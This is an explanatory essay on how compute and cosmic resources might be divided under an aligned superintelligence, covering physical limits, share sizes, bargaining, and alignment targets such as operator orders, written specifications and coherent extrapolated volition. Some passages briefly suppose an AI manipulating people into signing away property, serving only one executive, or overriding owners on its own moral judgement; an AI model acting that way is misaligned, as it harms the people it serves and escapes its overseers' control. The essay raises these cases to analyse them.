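# How compute would be distributed under an aligned superintelligence

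## What there would be to divide

AI systems run on computing power, and a society able to build vastly more of it than exists today would have to decide who may use how much. For example, three people might have a claim on the total. One would use it to live far longer, perhaps as a mind running on a computer. Another would create new minds and give them good lives. The third would use it to reduce suffering wherever it occurs. Each could use almost any amount, but the total is finite, so giving more to one person would leave less for the others.

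The question of how to distribute compute becomes serious with superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, because such a system could build far more computing power than any human industry. *Compute* means the hardware and energy that run AI systems, simulations or digital minds. Most people who ask how it would be distributed assume that the superintelligence is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intended. This assumption rules out the AI taking everything for its own purposes, but it doesn't settle whose goals the makers had in mind or how the three claimants would fare. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would need an instruction about how to divide compute, or some way of arriving at one.

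An aligned superintelligence could divide at most the *reachable universe*, the part of space that a civilization expanding from Earth could ever reach. Forum writers often call it the lightcone. The philosopher Toby Ord calls it the affectable universe in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) and puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing that leaves Earth now, including light, will ever reach a galaxy beyond that distance.

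### Why scarcity survives abundance

Computing takes energy, and physics sets a minimum. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *T* is the temperature of the machine and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At 290 kelvin, a mild day on Earth, this is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) applies the principle to a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around a star, that captures the Sun's light at 90% efficiency. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Dividing 90% of that by the energy needed to erase one bit gives a limit of roughly 10⁴⁷ operations per second. Better chips can approach this limit, but no chip at that temperature can exceed it if it erases information as it works.

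Running computers colder proportionally reduces the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but it takes more surface, and so more material, to radiate the waste heat. All the energy that enters a computer has to leave it again, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the temperature means sixteen times as much surface is needed to shed the same power. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) analyzes this trade-off and finds that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere. It also finds little or no advantage in nesting one shell inside another so that the outer computes on the waste heat of the inner, a possibility that the study of computational zones had left open.

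On Earth the heat limit arrives much sooner, because people have to live here. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, modelled an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants use about 1% more energy every year. The planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years, whether the energy comes from starlight, nuclear power or fossil fuels. The result is unsurprising, because 1% annual growth multiplies consumption by about 21,000 over a thousand years. Humanity now uses some 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figure, so it would then be using about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ watts, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

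In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 podcast interview, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that growth would be far faster than a thousand-year timescale implies, which would leave much less time to think about shares. Once AI-controlled machines can build more machines without human labour, Shulman expects the whole stock of industry to double in well under a year, and thinks energy supply could double about every month. Energy consumption would have to double between nine and ten times to reach the most that Shulman thinks the Earth could sustain. If an intelligence explosion (rapid AI progress driven by AI doing AI research) set off growth of this kind, people alive at the start would live to see it reach the planet's limits.

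None of this would matter if people ran out of uses for compute first, and they would surely have enough of some things. A forum post from July 2026, *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, gives the example of mansions, where extra floor space soon stops being worth much. The post argues that years of life are different because they increase roughly in proportion to energy, so a person with a thousand galaxies can go on living and thinking about a thousand times as long as a person with one. It criticizes *AI 2040*, a scenario in which property rights over space end up following the wealth people held before advanced AI. The post describes the poorer citizens of that future, though rich by present standards, as condemned to die about a thousand times sooner than the richest. Perhaps not everybody would value the millionth year of life as highly as the fiftieth, but there would still be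 uses for more compute as long as some people did. New minds are an even clearer case, since whoever thinks a happy life worth creating can usually think the same of the next.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives less appealing examples of what people might want: galaxies as collector's items, ever more shrines to themselves, or a larger art installation than a rival has. If two people each want more than the other, no total can satisfy both.

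### How large a share might be

Shulman's estimate for the Earth starts with the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Shulman judges that harvesting 5% or 10% of it would come close to the most energy use the planet can sustain. Five per cent is 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.25 million watts for each of 8 billion people, which Shulman rounds to a million. A human brain uses 20 watts, so if computers became as energy-efficient as brains, each person's share would support 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI labour at once (1,000,000 ÷ 20).

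What 50,000 brain-equivalents could do depends on the software. Shulman suggests taking skilled professionals who earn, say, $100 an hour as a lower bound. An AI working all 8,760 hours of the year at that wage would produce $876,000 worth of labour, and 50,000 would produce about $44 billion; Shulman rounds up and says more than $50 billion. Nobody would pay today's prices in a world with so much of this labour, but the figure conveys how rich an ordinary person with an equal share of one planet's energy could be.

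The rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as the Earth does. Shulman multiplies by a more cautious 1 billion and arrives at 50 trillion brain-equivalents per person; multiplying by 2 billion would give 100 trillion. Both figures are based on builders capturing about 4% of sunlight in space, the same fraction as on Earth. Capturing all of it would make either figure 25 times as large.

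For larger scales, Ord gives figures for the starlight of a whole galaxy and of the reachable universe. The table divides these figures, and Shulman's budget for the Earth, among 8 billion people, assuming throughout that a brain uses 20 watts.

| Source of energy | Total power (watts) | Power per person (watts) | Brain-equivalents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight usable on Earth | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 10⁶ | 50,000 |
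| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Starlight of the reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 5 × 10³⁶ | 2.5 × 10³⁵ |

Ord calculates that the reachable universe contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because astronomers do not know the number well. Divided among 8 billion people, that is two and a half galaxies each. The same region holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so each person's share would be at least 125 billion. *A Map of the Universe*, an older paper, estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, or 250 billion per person, which is near the lower end of Ord's range. Many galaxies are small and faint, so each person's share would give off only about an eighth as much starlight as the Milky Way.

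These numbers could be wrong by large factors in either direction. Ships that travel at only a tenth of the speed of light reach a tenth of the distance. Volume goes with the cube of distance, so the number of galaxies falls to a thousandth, which is 20 million, or one for every 400 people. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and no one knows how to use either. On the other hand, stars radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, while dropping matter into black holes converts 5.7% of it into energy. A civilisation that could do this would have far more energy than the table shows. All of Ord's distances rest on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant dark energy drives the expansion. If that model is badly mistaken, the reachable universe may have no such edge.

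According to Ord's paper, the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year out of reach. That is one part in 5 billion of the total, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02%. There is therefore no physical reason to settle the shares quickly, though there may be political ones. Equal resources also need not mean equal compute. The universe is cooling, and a colder machine uses less energy for each bit, so an owner who waited 500 billion years might get a trillion times as many operations out of the same energy. Ord treats this only as an upper bound. Some physicists have questioned the strategy, and hardware may not work at such temperatures. But if even a small part of the gain is real, an owner who waited could get more compute from one galaxy than others could get from many by using them now.

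Location matters as well. In a comment on Guthmann's forum essay *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026), a reader named Denkenberger described an equal share "extremely roughly" as an Earth-sized piece of the collectors around the Sun, a star in the Milky Way and a galaxy. With 200 billion stars in the Milky Way, each person would get 25 rather than one. Denkenberger also noted that the star would typically take thousands of years to reach. The piece near the Sun is a minute fraction of the whole, but it is the only one that would matter much to somebody who wants results this century.

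### What half a share costs

How much it matters to a person to lose part of their share depends on how they value extra resources. Each extra unit is worth as much as the last if their preferences are *linear*, and less than the last if they are *diminishing*. Economists often model diminishing preferences with a logarithm, so every doubling of resources is worth the same amount.

Suppose a person has one unit today and expects 1,000, but receives only 500. Going from 1 to 1,000 takes 9.97 doublings, and going from 1 to 500 takes 8.97, so with logarithmic utility the person loses about a tenth of the expected gain. With linear utility, the gain falls from 999 units to 499, so the person loses about half of it. The difference grows with the size of the expected share. An average person today uses about 1,500 watts, and a share of all reachable starlight would be about 111 doublings above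 that. Losing half of such a share would remove less than 1% of the expected gain under logarithmic utility, but still half of it under linear utility.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundance could reduce conflict, bases its argument on a comparison between small and large growth. In its example, two actors with logarithmic utility each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50%, an actor who seizes 90% of it gains nearly two and a half times as much utility as one who settles for an even split, which is a strong motive to fight. If the total grows a thousandfold, seizing 90% adds only about 8% to the gain from an even split, and hardly anyone would risk a war for that. According to a footnote, real people's preferences are not exactly logarithmic: most would be far keener to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. Such preferences make the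 argument stronger.

This argument fails for linear preferences, because an actor who has them gains 80% more by taking nine tenths instead of half, however large the total becomes. Linear preferences also change attitudes to risk. Someone who has one unit might be offered a choice between a certain 1,000 units and a coin toss that leaves them with 2,000 if they win and their one unit if they lose. With logarithmic utility, the toss is worth about 5.5 doublings and the certain share about ten, so the person declines the toss. A person with linear utility is nearly indifferent, but would hold back from gambling on total victory because of the damage that the struggle itself would do.

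This is why the dispute over shares is sharpest between parties with linear preferences. People who mainly want long, comfortable lives near home need only a tiny fraction of the 20 billion galaxies. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a group with ordinary moral views that takes the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible in the universe, take all the other galaxies. Each side gets nearly everything it wants. No such arrangement is possible between two groups that each want to fill every galaxy with worshippers of their own god, because every galaxy one group gains is lost to the other.

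Someone who wants to reduce suffering fits neither pattern well, because how much compute that person needs depends on what the other owners do with theirs. A small share would be plenty if nobody creates suffering, but even a large one may not be enough if many people are careless or cruel. This person mainly wants a say over how others use their shares.

It is hard to know how many people would have linear preferences once they were this rich. Forethought argues that such preferences would come to dominate spending, because as people grow richer they satisfy the wants that fade quickly and spend the rest on whichever want fades most slowly. That want need not be generous, since somebody may value 2,000 years of private bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. The essay also notes that billionaires, whose personal needs are presumably well met, give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6%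 of the expected returns on their fortunes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* raises doubt about whether spending would shift in this way, because people's behaviour today also fits a model in which they devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of good, however rich they become. The billionaires' 6% seems to fit the fixed-fraction model at least as well as the first one, but present fortunes are tiny compared with the ones in question, and neither model has been tested at that scale.

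### A rule or a deal

The shares could come about in two ways. In one, a single decision-maker applies a rule. Guthmann describes a version in which the state takes over all capital shortly before superintelligence arrives, then hands control to an AI whose constitution requires equal distribution. The AI might use markets as a tool, but nobody's previous wealth or power would affect what they received. Tamsin Leake's proposal that each person get an equal share of compute is also such a rule.

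Alternatively, several parties might strike a deal. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, observes that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. Economists have precise models of where such a compromise might settle, such as the Nash bargaining solution, a formula for dividing the gains from agreement. In each of these models, the outcome depends on factors that an equal-share rule ignores, especially each party's power and what would happen if the talks failed.

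If a faction has a tenth of the world's people and nine tenths of its chips, a rule of equal shares per person gives its members 10% between them, while a deal that follows power could give them closer to 90%. The two processes can also overlap. Factions may bargain and then agree on equal shares because no other formula is acceptable to all of them, and a rule needs an author, whose authority may come from a struggle or a negotiation. One reader objected to Guthmann's plan on roughly this ground, saying it amounts to "enlightened despotism" under a ruler nobody could challenge.

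Which process would occur is a causal question, separate from the moral question of which division would be fair. A proof that rational factions would settle on 90 to 10 would be no reason to think the smaller party deserved so little. Nor would a convincing moral case for equal shares give the owners of the chips a motive to hand them over. Guthmann's argument needs both kinds of claim. The moral claim is that wealth from before superintelligence entitles no one to more control afterwards. The prediction is that redistribution will become improbable once superintelligence exists, which is why Guthmann wants it done beforehand. Guthmann also does not think that dividing equally among the living settles the moral question, since it seems "somewhat unjustified" to put everything within reach under the control of the people who happen to exist now.

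## What acting for humanity could mean

The AI in Guthmann's plan, which enforces equal distribution, would count as aligned. So would an AI that gave every galaxy to the shareholders of one company, if its makers had intended that. How compute is divided therefore depends on what the AI has to be faithful to. The four main candidates are the orders of whoever operates the AI, a written specification combined with national law, the wishes humanity would have if it knew more and had thought longer, and the AI's own judgement of what is right.

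### Orders from an operator

An AI that simply obeys will divide compute however its operator wants, whether that operator is a chief executive, a board or a government. An operator who values each additional galaxy much less than the one before might keep one and give away the other 20 billion with almost no personal loss, while one who values every galaxy equally would feel the loss of each. Either could choose equal shares, but everyone else would have their share only because the operator chose to give it to them.

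An operator might also never think about most of the resources there are to divide. Many people would probably accept ten billion years of peace, discovery and joy for everybody on Earth, even if humanity could never use anything outside the solar system. That future would be wonderful by present standards, but an obedient AI told to bring it about on those terms would leave unused all but about one part in 10²⁰ of the starlight in the reachable universe.

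### A written specification and the law

Developers already write down how their models should behave and train them to comply. OpenAI's Model Spec, in the version in force at the start of 2026, prohibits a model from adopting goals of its own such as raising OpenAI's revenue, accumulating compute or credentials, or enforcing laws and morality. It also prohibits helping with mass surveillance or the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. Rules like these limit what an AI can take for itself and prevent some ways a user could dominate other people, but they don't cover how to divide wealth.

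An AI trained on such a document would presumably leave that question to the institutions that settle it now. It would serve paying customers, respect contracts and tax law, and defer to a board or a regulator when its instructions didn't cover a case. When galaxies came up for sale, early investors in AI would get them because they had the money, without anyone having to decide that they deserved them.

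Who benefits could depend on whether the document tells a model to listen to its parent company or to the government when the two conflict. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the essayist Scott Alexander suggests asking the US government to check which one specifications put first. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could easily get companies to put the government first, and that this might have "cosmic ramifications later on". Putting the company first would give its owners the final say over the proceeds, while putting a democratic government first would let voters tax and redistribute them. But the United States has only about 4% of the world's people, and its voters might share generously with one another and leave out everyone else.

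Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that market economies under democratic government are the best approach to the far future, even after transformative AI and the settlement of space. They think writers who worry about small errors becoming permanent underestimate how well liberal societies have avoided similar predicted crises. If they are right, nobody has to find the correct division of compute in advance, because markets and elections can correct a bad one. But those institutions developed in societies that depended on their citizens' work, and they may not work as well in one that doesn't.

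### Whether today's wealth would carry over

The blogger L Rudolf L, whose argument Alexander summarises and answers, expects wealth inequality to persist. He argues that once AI does all the labour, including founding and running companies, nobody can become rich by working. Everyone also gets about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same return. An owner who starts with wealth *W* has *W* × *R*ᵗ after *t* years, where *R* is the factor by which investments grow each year. Because *R*ᵗ is the same for everybody, the ratio between any two fortunes stays the same. Someone who starts with a thousand times as much as a neighbour will always have a thousand times as much.

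Alexander's own numbers illustrate this. Suppose investments grow a thousandfold in a year, and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while someone who started with $1 billion has $1 trillion. The billionaire's investments are worth 40,000 times the saver's, the same ratio as at the start.

The ratio stays the same only if both people invest the same proportion of what they have, and poorer people usually have to spend a larger share of their money. If one person owns $1 million and another $1,000, and each spends $500 before investing the rest, the ratio rises from 1,000 to almost 2,000. So inequality might well grow before it froze. L Rudolf L expects inequality to grow because shares in AI companies may rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else during the transition.

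The political part of the argument is that rich countries redistribute partly because their power depends on an educated and mobile workforce, which can demand a share of what it produces. Cheap AI labour would remove that pressure. The best outcome L Rudolf L foresees is something like a richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everybody lives well but people are important only because of something they or a relative did before advanced AI arrived.

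Alexander lists eight reasons for doubting this, and considers government intervention one of the likelier ones. Voters who tolerate great fortunes while growth depends on capitalists may be less tolerant once the rich are immortal and no longer work. Even a small tax would greatly reduce inequality if people lived long enough. Suppose a state takes 2% of all wealth every year and divides it equally among everyone, and everybody reinvests at the same return. The gap between each person's wealth and the average, as a multiple of the average, then shrinks by 2% a year. Someone who starts with a million times the average has about 130,000 times the average after a century and about 40 times after five. This assumes the rich can't move their wealth beyond the state's reach, which might be hard to guarantee once they can leave the solar system.

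Some of Alexander's other reasons are weaker for compute. He says there may be nothing left worth buying, but anyone with linear preferences would still want more compute. He also argues that space is too large for plutocrats to fill by themselves. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, or some 130 million for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. If the billionaires populated those stars with descendants of roughly equal wealth, most people who ever lived would be about equal, and the poor who stayed on Earth would be what Alexander calls "a rounding error". Measured inequality would be very low, even though most of the people alive at the start had received almost nothing.

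Companies could also limit the effect in advance. OpenAI once capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with all further profit going to a nonprofit. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and guessed that the plan was to pay out most of the money as a basic income. At the end of 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to change the arrangement.

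All of this assumes that property rights survive. A title to land or shares is a record that somebody is prepared to defend by force, and whoever commanded a superintelligence would have most of the force. The Aztecs' gold did little to protect them from the Spanish. If an AI were loyal only to a company's chief executive, the board's legal right to dismiss that person would hardly matter. Even an AI that respected contracts might be clever enough to persuade people to sign away everything they owned. And an AI that cared about humanity in general would have no obvious reason to preserve the existing pattern of ownership.

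Most of these examples, however, involve an AI that obeys one operator or acts on some idea of the common good. An AI trained to follow a public specification is different. Turning it into one person's tool would mean changing the document over objections from alignment staff, shareholders and the government, or changing it secretly with very competent accomplices. Many of the people whose agreement mattered would be rich and would want money to keep its value. The first superintelligence might also come soon after the first AI that can do a remote worker's job, leaving little time to design another system, so instructions written for the earlier AI could carry over.

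This reply makes the survival of property plausible, but its assumptions could easily fail. A specification written for chatbots may not govern a far more capable system in situations its writers never considered, even if the AI behaves well in familiar ones. The rules could also change without a lone conspirator, since a whole company might favour itself, or a committee of executives and officials might keep control of the AIs while leaving everybody else's bank accounts untouched. Under such a committee, people could stay rich by present standards and still have no say over what happens to the galaxies.

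### The wishes humanity would have

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a target that depends on neither owners nor officials. It starts from the difference between what people ask for and what they want. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A would fulfil his request without getting him what he wants. An AI built on CEV would model people's minds to work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed. For example, someone who now wants a thousand galaxies might turn out to want only assurance that nobody else could ever threaten them.

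Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive, about six billion people when he wrote. He says the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else", and he asks anyone who disagrees to recommend a rule without naming themselves. Someone called Dennis may think it fair that he should own the world, but nobody else has a reason to recommend a rule that names Dennis. Under this restriction, people will find it hard to do better than including everyone.

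In another of Yudkowsky's thought experiments, al-Qaeda programmers can build such an AI and are afraid of getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. That person would never follow advice to extrapolate only Muslims, but the programmers could recommend extrapolating the whole world, and Yudkowsky could recommend the same to them. People also have less reason to fight over who builds the AI first if it will serve everybody regardless of who builds it.

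Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, also restricts it to people who currently exist. In Yudkowsky's original text, those people's extrapolated wishes would determine, for example, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

Counting everyone equally in this way gives each person an equal say in the AI's instructions, but not necessarily an equal amount of compute. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might be for equal shares, larger shares for people with greater needs, or no shares at all. Yudkowsky lists the end of private property among the changes that could shock people today.

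#### Where wishes conflict

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60%. He also proposes that it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring about one specific outcome. If these rules governed compute, banning its use for torture would need relatively little consensus, while giving each person exactly two and a half galaxies would need a great deal. Yudkowsky had doubts about the rules before he finished the text, however, because requiring compromise might make it too hard to replace a bad starting procedure with a better one.

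If no agreement emerges, the AI should not guess, and might call a programmer or shut itself down. Yudkowsky would allow a few further attempts, such as extrapolating people's growth further or taking the steps in a different order, but accepts that humanity may want nothing in the relevant sense. If there were no agreement about shares, compute would presumably stay with whoever already held it, or go to whoever could take it.

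People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20% of humanity turns out to care about fairness. The other 80% could pass a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent beings and torturing them. Selfish voters would lose nothing under this rule, and the existing distribution of compute would stay the same. Yudkowsky still opposes writing a bill of rights into the starting procedure to prevent this, because he thinks the programmers would then be ruling the world themselves. He would permit at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and stop the AI but not edit its plans.

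Strict majority rule would be worse. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers procedures that always choose what a majority prefers. If a united 51% mildly wanted the other 49% to suffer, the AI would have to hurt the 49% as much as possible. Minorities would have more protection if delegates for each person bargained inside the AI. But in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg found that one such scheme gives outsized power to people who want to thwart others.

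Yudkowsky thinks that giving each person their own domain, governed only by their extrapolated wishes, could be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point. A collective decision could later divide the world into individual domains, but people in separate domains would have no way to change the rules that created them. The programmers' first definition of an individual would be permanent, so it would have to be correct. Yudkowsky worries, for example, that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, so a rule applied literally might have the infant develop into something else. The same objection applies to any equal-share rule that developers make permanent. It is weaker against a rule that includes an amendment procedure. CEV doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because someone still has to choose at the start whose wishes to extrapolate.

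#### How much people would agree

People disagree about whether reflection would lead everyone to the same values. In a discussion attached to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant denies that all human values would converge. Another replies that a Catholic and a hedonic utilitarian, who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter, might end up agreeing, because Catholicism is false and the Catholic would stop believing it after learning enough true information. This reply works only for disagreements that rest on facts. Two people who know all the relevant facts may still each prefer that their own children have the compute.

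Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that agreement also depends on the amount of resources available. Two people who each want at least one apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but may be unable to avoid conflict if there is only one. So nobody can tell whether humanity's wishes are compatible without knowing what resources the AI has. With the whole reachable universe to share, modest wants would be compatible, but linear preferences would still conflict.

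A developer could avoid the need for people to agree by extrapolating only one person's values. The forum writer Habryka, in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), argues that even this would probably turn out well. On this view, much of what dictators do is what anyone would have to do to stay in power, and they would not need to do it once they were completely secure. Habryka guesses that the vast majority of people, including bad actors, would on reflection want a world full of happy and fulfilled beings. A commenter objected that a selfish ruler might create very little and store most of the resources within reach to prolong a single life. Habryka answered that most people want children, whose descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

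Both are guesses about how a mind would develop under conditions nobody has experienced. Even on Habryka's optimistic view, the happy beings might be copies or children of the ruler, so almost everyone alive today could end up with no compute. Habryka still wants broad representation, partly because handing the future to whoever moves fastest would encourage people to race for it.

Recent plans for advanced AI seldom mention CEV, perhaps partly because it is technically demanding. Arbital recommends it only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to a complicated target. CEV is also hard to explain, whereas "everyone gets the same" takes four words. A plan that needs public support should be simple enough to explain in a paragraph, and an ordinary intelligent reader should find it fair. People would also have to trust versions of themselves that have thought for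 perhaps a thousand years and may want things their present selves find alien. One possible fix is for the AI to do what those future selves would do to help the present ones, rather than what they would want for themselves. This makes CEV more attractive but no easier to explain.

### The AI's own judgement

The last possibility is to let the superintelligence decide what is right and act on it. Alexander imagines AIs that rule like benevolent gods and either remove inequality at once or let the wealthy enjoy their status for a generation or two first, so that they don't feel robbed. But an AI that was trying to do right could reach very different conclusions about compute. If it believed that people have equal claims to natural resources, it would divide them equally. If it decided that what matters most is whether property was acquired justly, it might protect existing owners. A total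 utilitarian AI would give compute to whatever use produced the most wellbeing, which might mean creating vast numbers of new minds and leaving hardly anything for the 8 billion people already here.

Alexander doubts that anyone will choose this target, because companies and governments always have an interest in making their AI follow them instead. Even an unselfish developer might want to keep an off switch in case the AI's moral conclusions were wrong. Yudkowsky argues that humans have hundreds of drives, so an AI that applied ten good principles written by its programmers would disregard everything those principles left out. An AI with a much richer understanding of morality might avoid this problem, but people would still have to decide whether to trust its answer about shares of compute before they could check it.

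### Which targets favour equal shares

None of the four targets makes an equal division likely by itself, though CEV probably comes closest. Most people would gain from equal shares, because a few people own so much that most own less than the average. Equality per person is also an obvious compromise for people who can agree on little else. But CEV takes into account how strongly people object as well as how many people are on each side, and reflection might persuade people that need or the welfare of new minds matters more than equality. CEV therefore leaves the question open, with some reason to expect a fairly broad distribution.

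If the AI follows a written specification and existing law, equal shares are unlikely unless someone writes them in before the wealth arrives. *AI 2040* tries to do this by giving everyone a ticket for property in space. Equal shares are even less likely if the AI obeys an operator, because someone who could keep everything would have to accept one eight-billionth instead. If the AI uses its own judgement, the outcome depends on which moral view it reaches, and nobody can predict that with much confidence.

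## Equal shares for every person

An equal-share rule divides some stock of resources equally among everyone alive on a chosen date. If the stock is *R* and there are *N* people, each starts with *R*/*N*. The rule sets only the starting shares, so someone who uses up their share in a century has no claim to another.

Proposals for equal shares differ over what to divide and what people may do with their share. Some would divide everything, including factories and data centres that already have owners, while others would divide only what nobody owns yet. Most would give people some form of property, but Guthmann would provide them with a good life without giving them property.

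### What each person would get

Tamsin Leake proposes the simplest version, in which everyone alive at the start would get a roughly equal share of all the compute the reachable universe will ever yield and choose how to use it. Leake assumes for simplicity that everyone has become a mind running on a computer, so compute is the only resource that matters. Someone who mainly wants to go on living could use their whole share for that, possibly until the universe can no longer support life. Someone else could use part of theirs to create new people, accepting that this may eventually leave too little for themselves. People who like markets could form a society that allocates its members' compute through trade, and nobody else would have to join.

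Leake would still forbid a few things. In the comments on *everything is okay*, Leake's short story about life under a benevolent AI, a reader worries about people who rewrite their own minds, go mad and suffer terribly. The reader would let a few trusted friends restore an earlier backup. Leake would let people try almost anything but have the AI step in when somebody seems to be suffering too much, so nobody could stay in a "sufficiently bad hell", even one they had chosen. Leake's preferred utopia would have no children, only copies of existing people, because the rules for children are too hard to work out.

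The computer scientist Mark Miller and co-authors propose dividing only the unclaimed resources of space. They would distribute tradable rights to these resources gradually. This would leave existing property alone, and an early mistake would affect only part of the total.

Tradeable rights also appear in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues recommend rather than forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the epilogue, every person gets lottery tickets worth, on average, one ten-billionth of the reachable universe.

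In Opper's *Suppose you are in this hypothetical future situation*, six AI models answer a question that appears to describe the same design in more detail. Space beyond the solar system is divided into parcels that grow with distance, from single stars in the Milky Way to whole galaxies further out. Each person has a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning each parcel. Owners can trade their lottery tickets and parcels, and can do nearly anything with them that doesn't violate a universal bill of rights.

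If a lottery divided 20 billion galaxies and the Milky Way's 200 billion stars among 10 billion people, the average person would win two galaxies and 20 stars. If each galaxy and star is drawn independently, the number a person wins follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. About 98% of people would win between 10 and 30 stars. Galaxies would be distributed much less evenly. The chance of winning none is e⁻², or 13.5%, so about 1.35 billion people would get no galaxy, while about 5% of people would win five or more.

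Equal tickets therefore lead to unequal winnings. People who dislike the risk could remove most of it by pooling. If 10,000 people combined their tickets, they could expect 20,000 galaxies and would almost certainly get within 3% of that. Four of the six models on Opper's page recommended some form of pooling.

The most likely reason for using a lottery is practical. Dividing every galaxy equally would give each person a few stars in each of billions of galaxies, surrounded by strangers' stars, while a lottery gives whole galaxies to single owners. Officials also don't have to decide how many distant galaxies are worth one nearby star, because everyone has the same chance of winning either.

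Guthmann's plan for an AI that controls all capital involves no tickets or titles. Guthmann compares it to a zoo that feeds its gorillas a fixed amount and otherwise lets them live as they like. Keepers who care about the gorillas' welfare would have no reason to give the strongest one more bananas. Guthmann trusts the AI to find a relatively fair way to allocate scarce things, such as homes in New York City.

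Guthmann expects such a system to provide plenty even if it were only 1% as productive as a market economy run by superintelligence. On Shulman's figures for the Earth alone, 1% of a person's share would be 500 brain-equivalents, which at $100 an hour would do about $440 million worth of work a year, more than enough for a comfortable life. But someone who wants to create as many happy minds as possible could create only 1% as many as under the market economy.

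The gorillas also have no say over how the zoo spends the rest of its budget. A person who wants to live far longer might do well under this plan, but people who want to create new minds or prevent suffering elsewhere would have no compute of their own and could only hope that the AI shared their aims. Guthmann would nevertheless be "quite happy" with the equal shares in *AI 2040*, and thinks they are much better than letting 10,000 people control 90% of everything.

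In a comment on Guthmann's essay, David Mathers describes the idea as keeping capitalism but making everyone a capitalist, now that AIs can be the workers. Mathers adds that this description highlights a risk to the AIs' wellbeing. If AIs can be better or worse off, a rule that counts only humans leaves out most of the minds doing the work.

### A slice of one company's compute

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested something similar for the near future. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the compute that runs a future model, which he called GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman mentioned a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but he thought that making AI as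 cheap as possible might have the same effect. In 2026 he turned to collective ownership of compute or of equity in AI companies.

A share of one company's compute is tiny compared with a share of everything. If a company's data centres draw 10 billion watts and it divides all of that among 8 billion people, each person gets 1.25 watts, about a sixteenth of what a human brain uses. Shulman's budget for the Earth would give each person a million times as much. A share of a model's compute could still be very useful to someone who can't afford a subscription, but it wouldn't support one person's mind, let alone a new civilization.

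A fixed amount of compute also wouldn't grow. If the world's total doubled every year, each person's fraction of it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years. A fixed percentage would avoid this. In *AI 2040*, governments pay a citizen's dividend whose value follows the amount of compute in the world. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, doubling every four months.

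These shares differ in how much control they give people, as well as in size. A person with a slice of GPT-7 could use it only for what OpenAI's model would do, and only as long as OpenAI kept the service running. A dividend comes with fewer conditions, but a later government could cut it. The owner of a star wouldn't depend on OpenAI or on government payments, provided that somebody protected their ownership.

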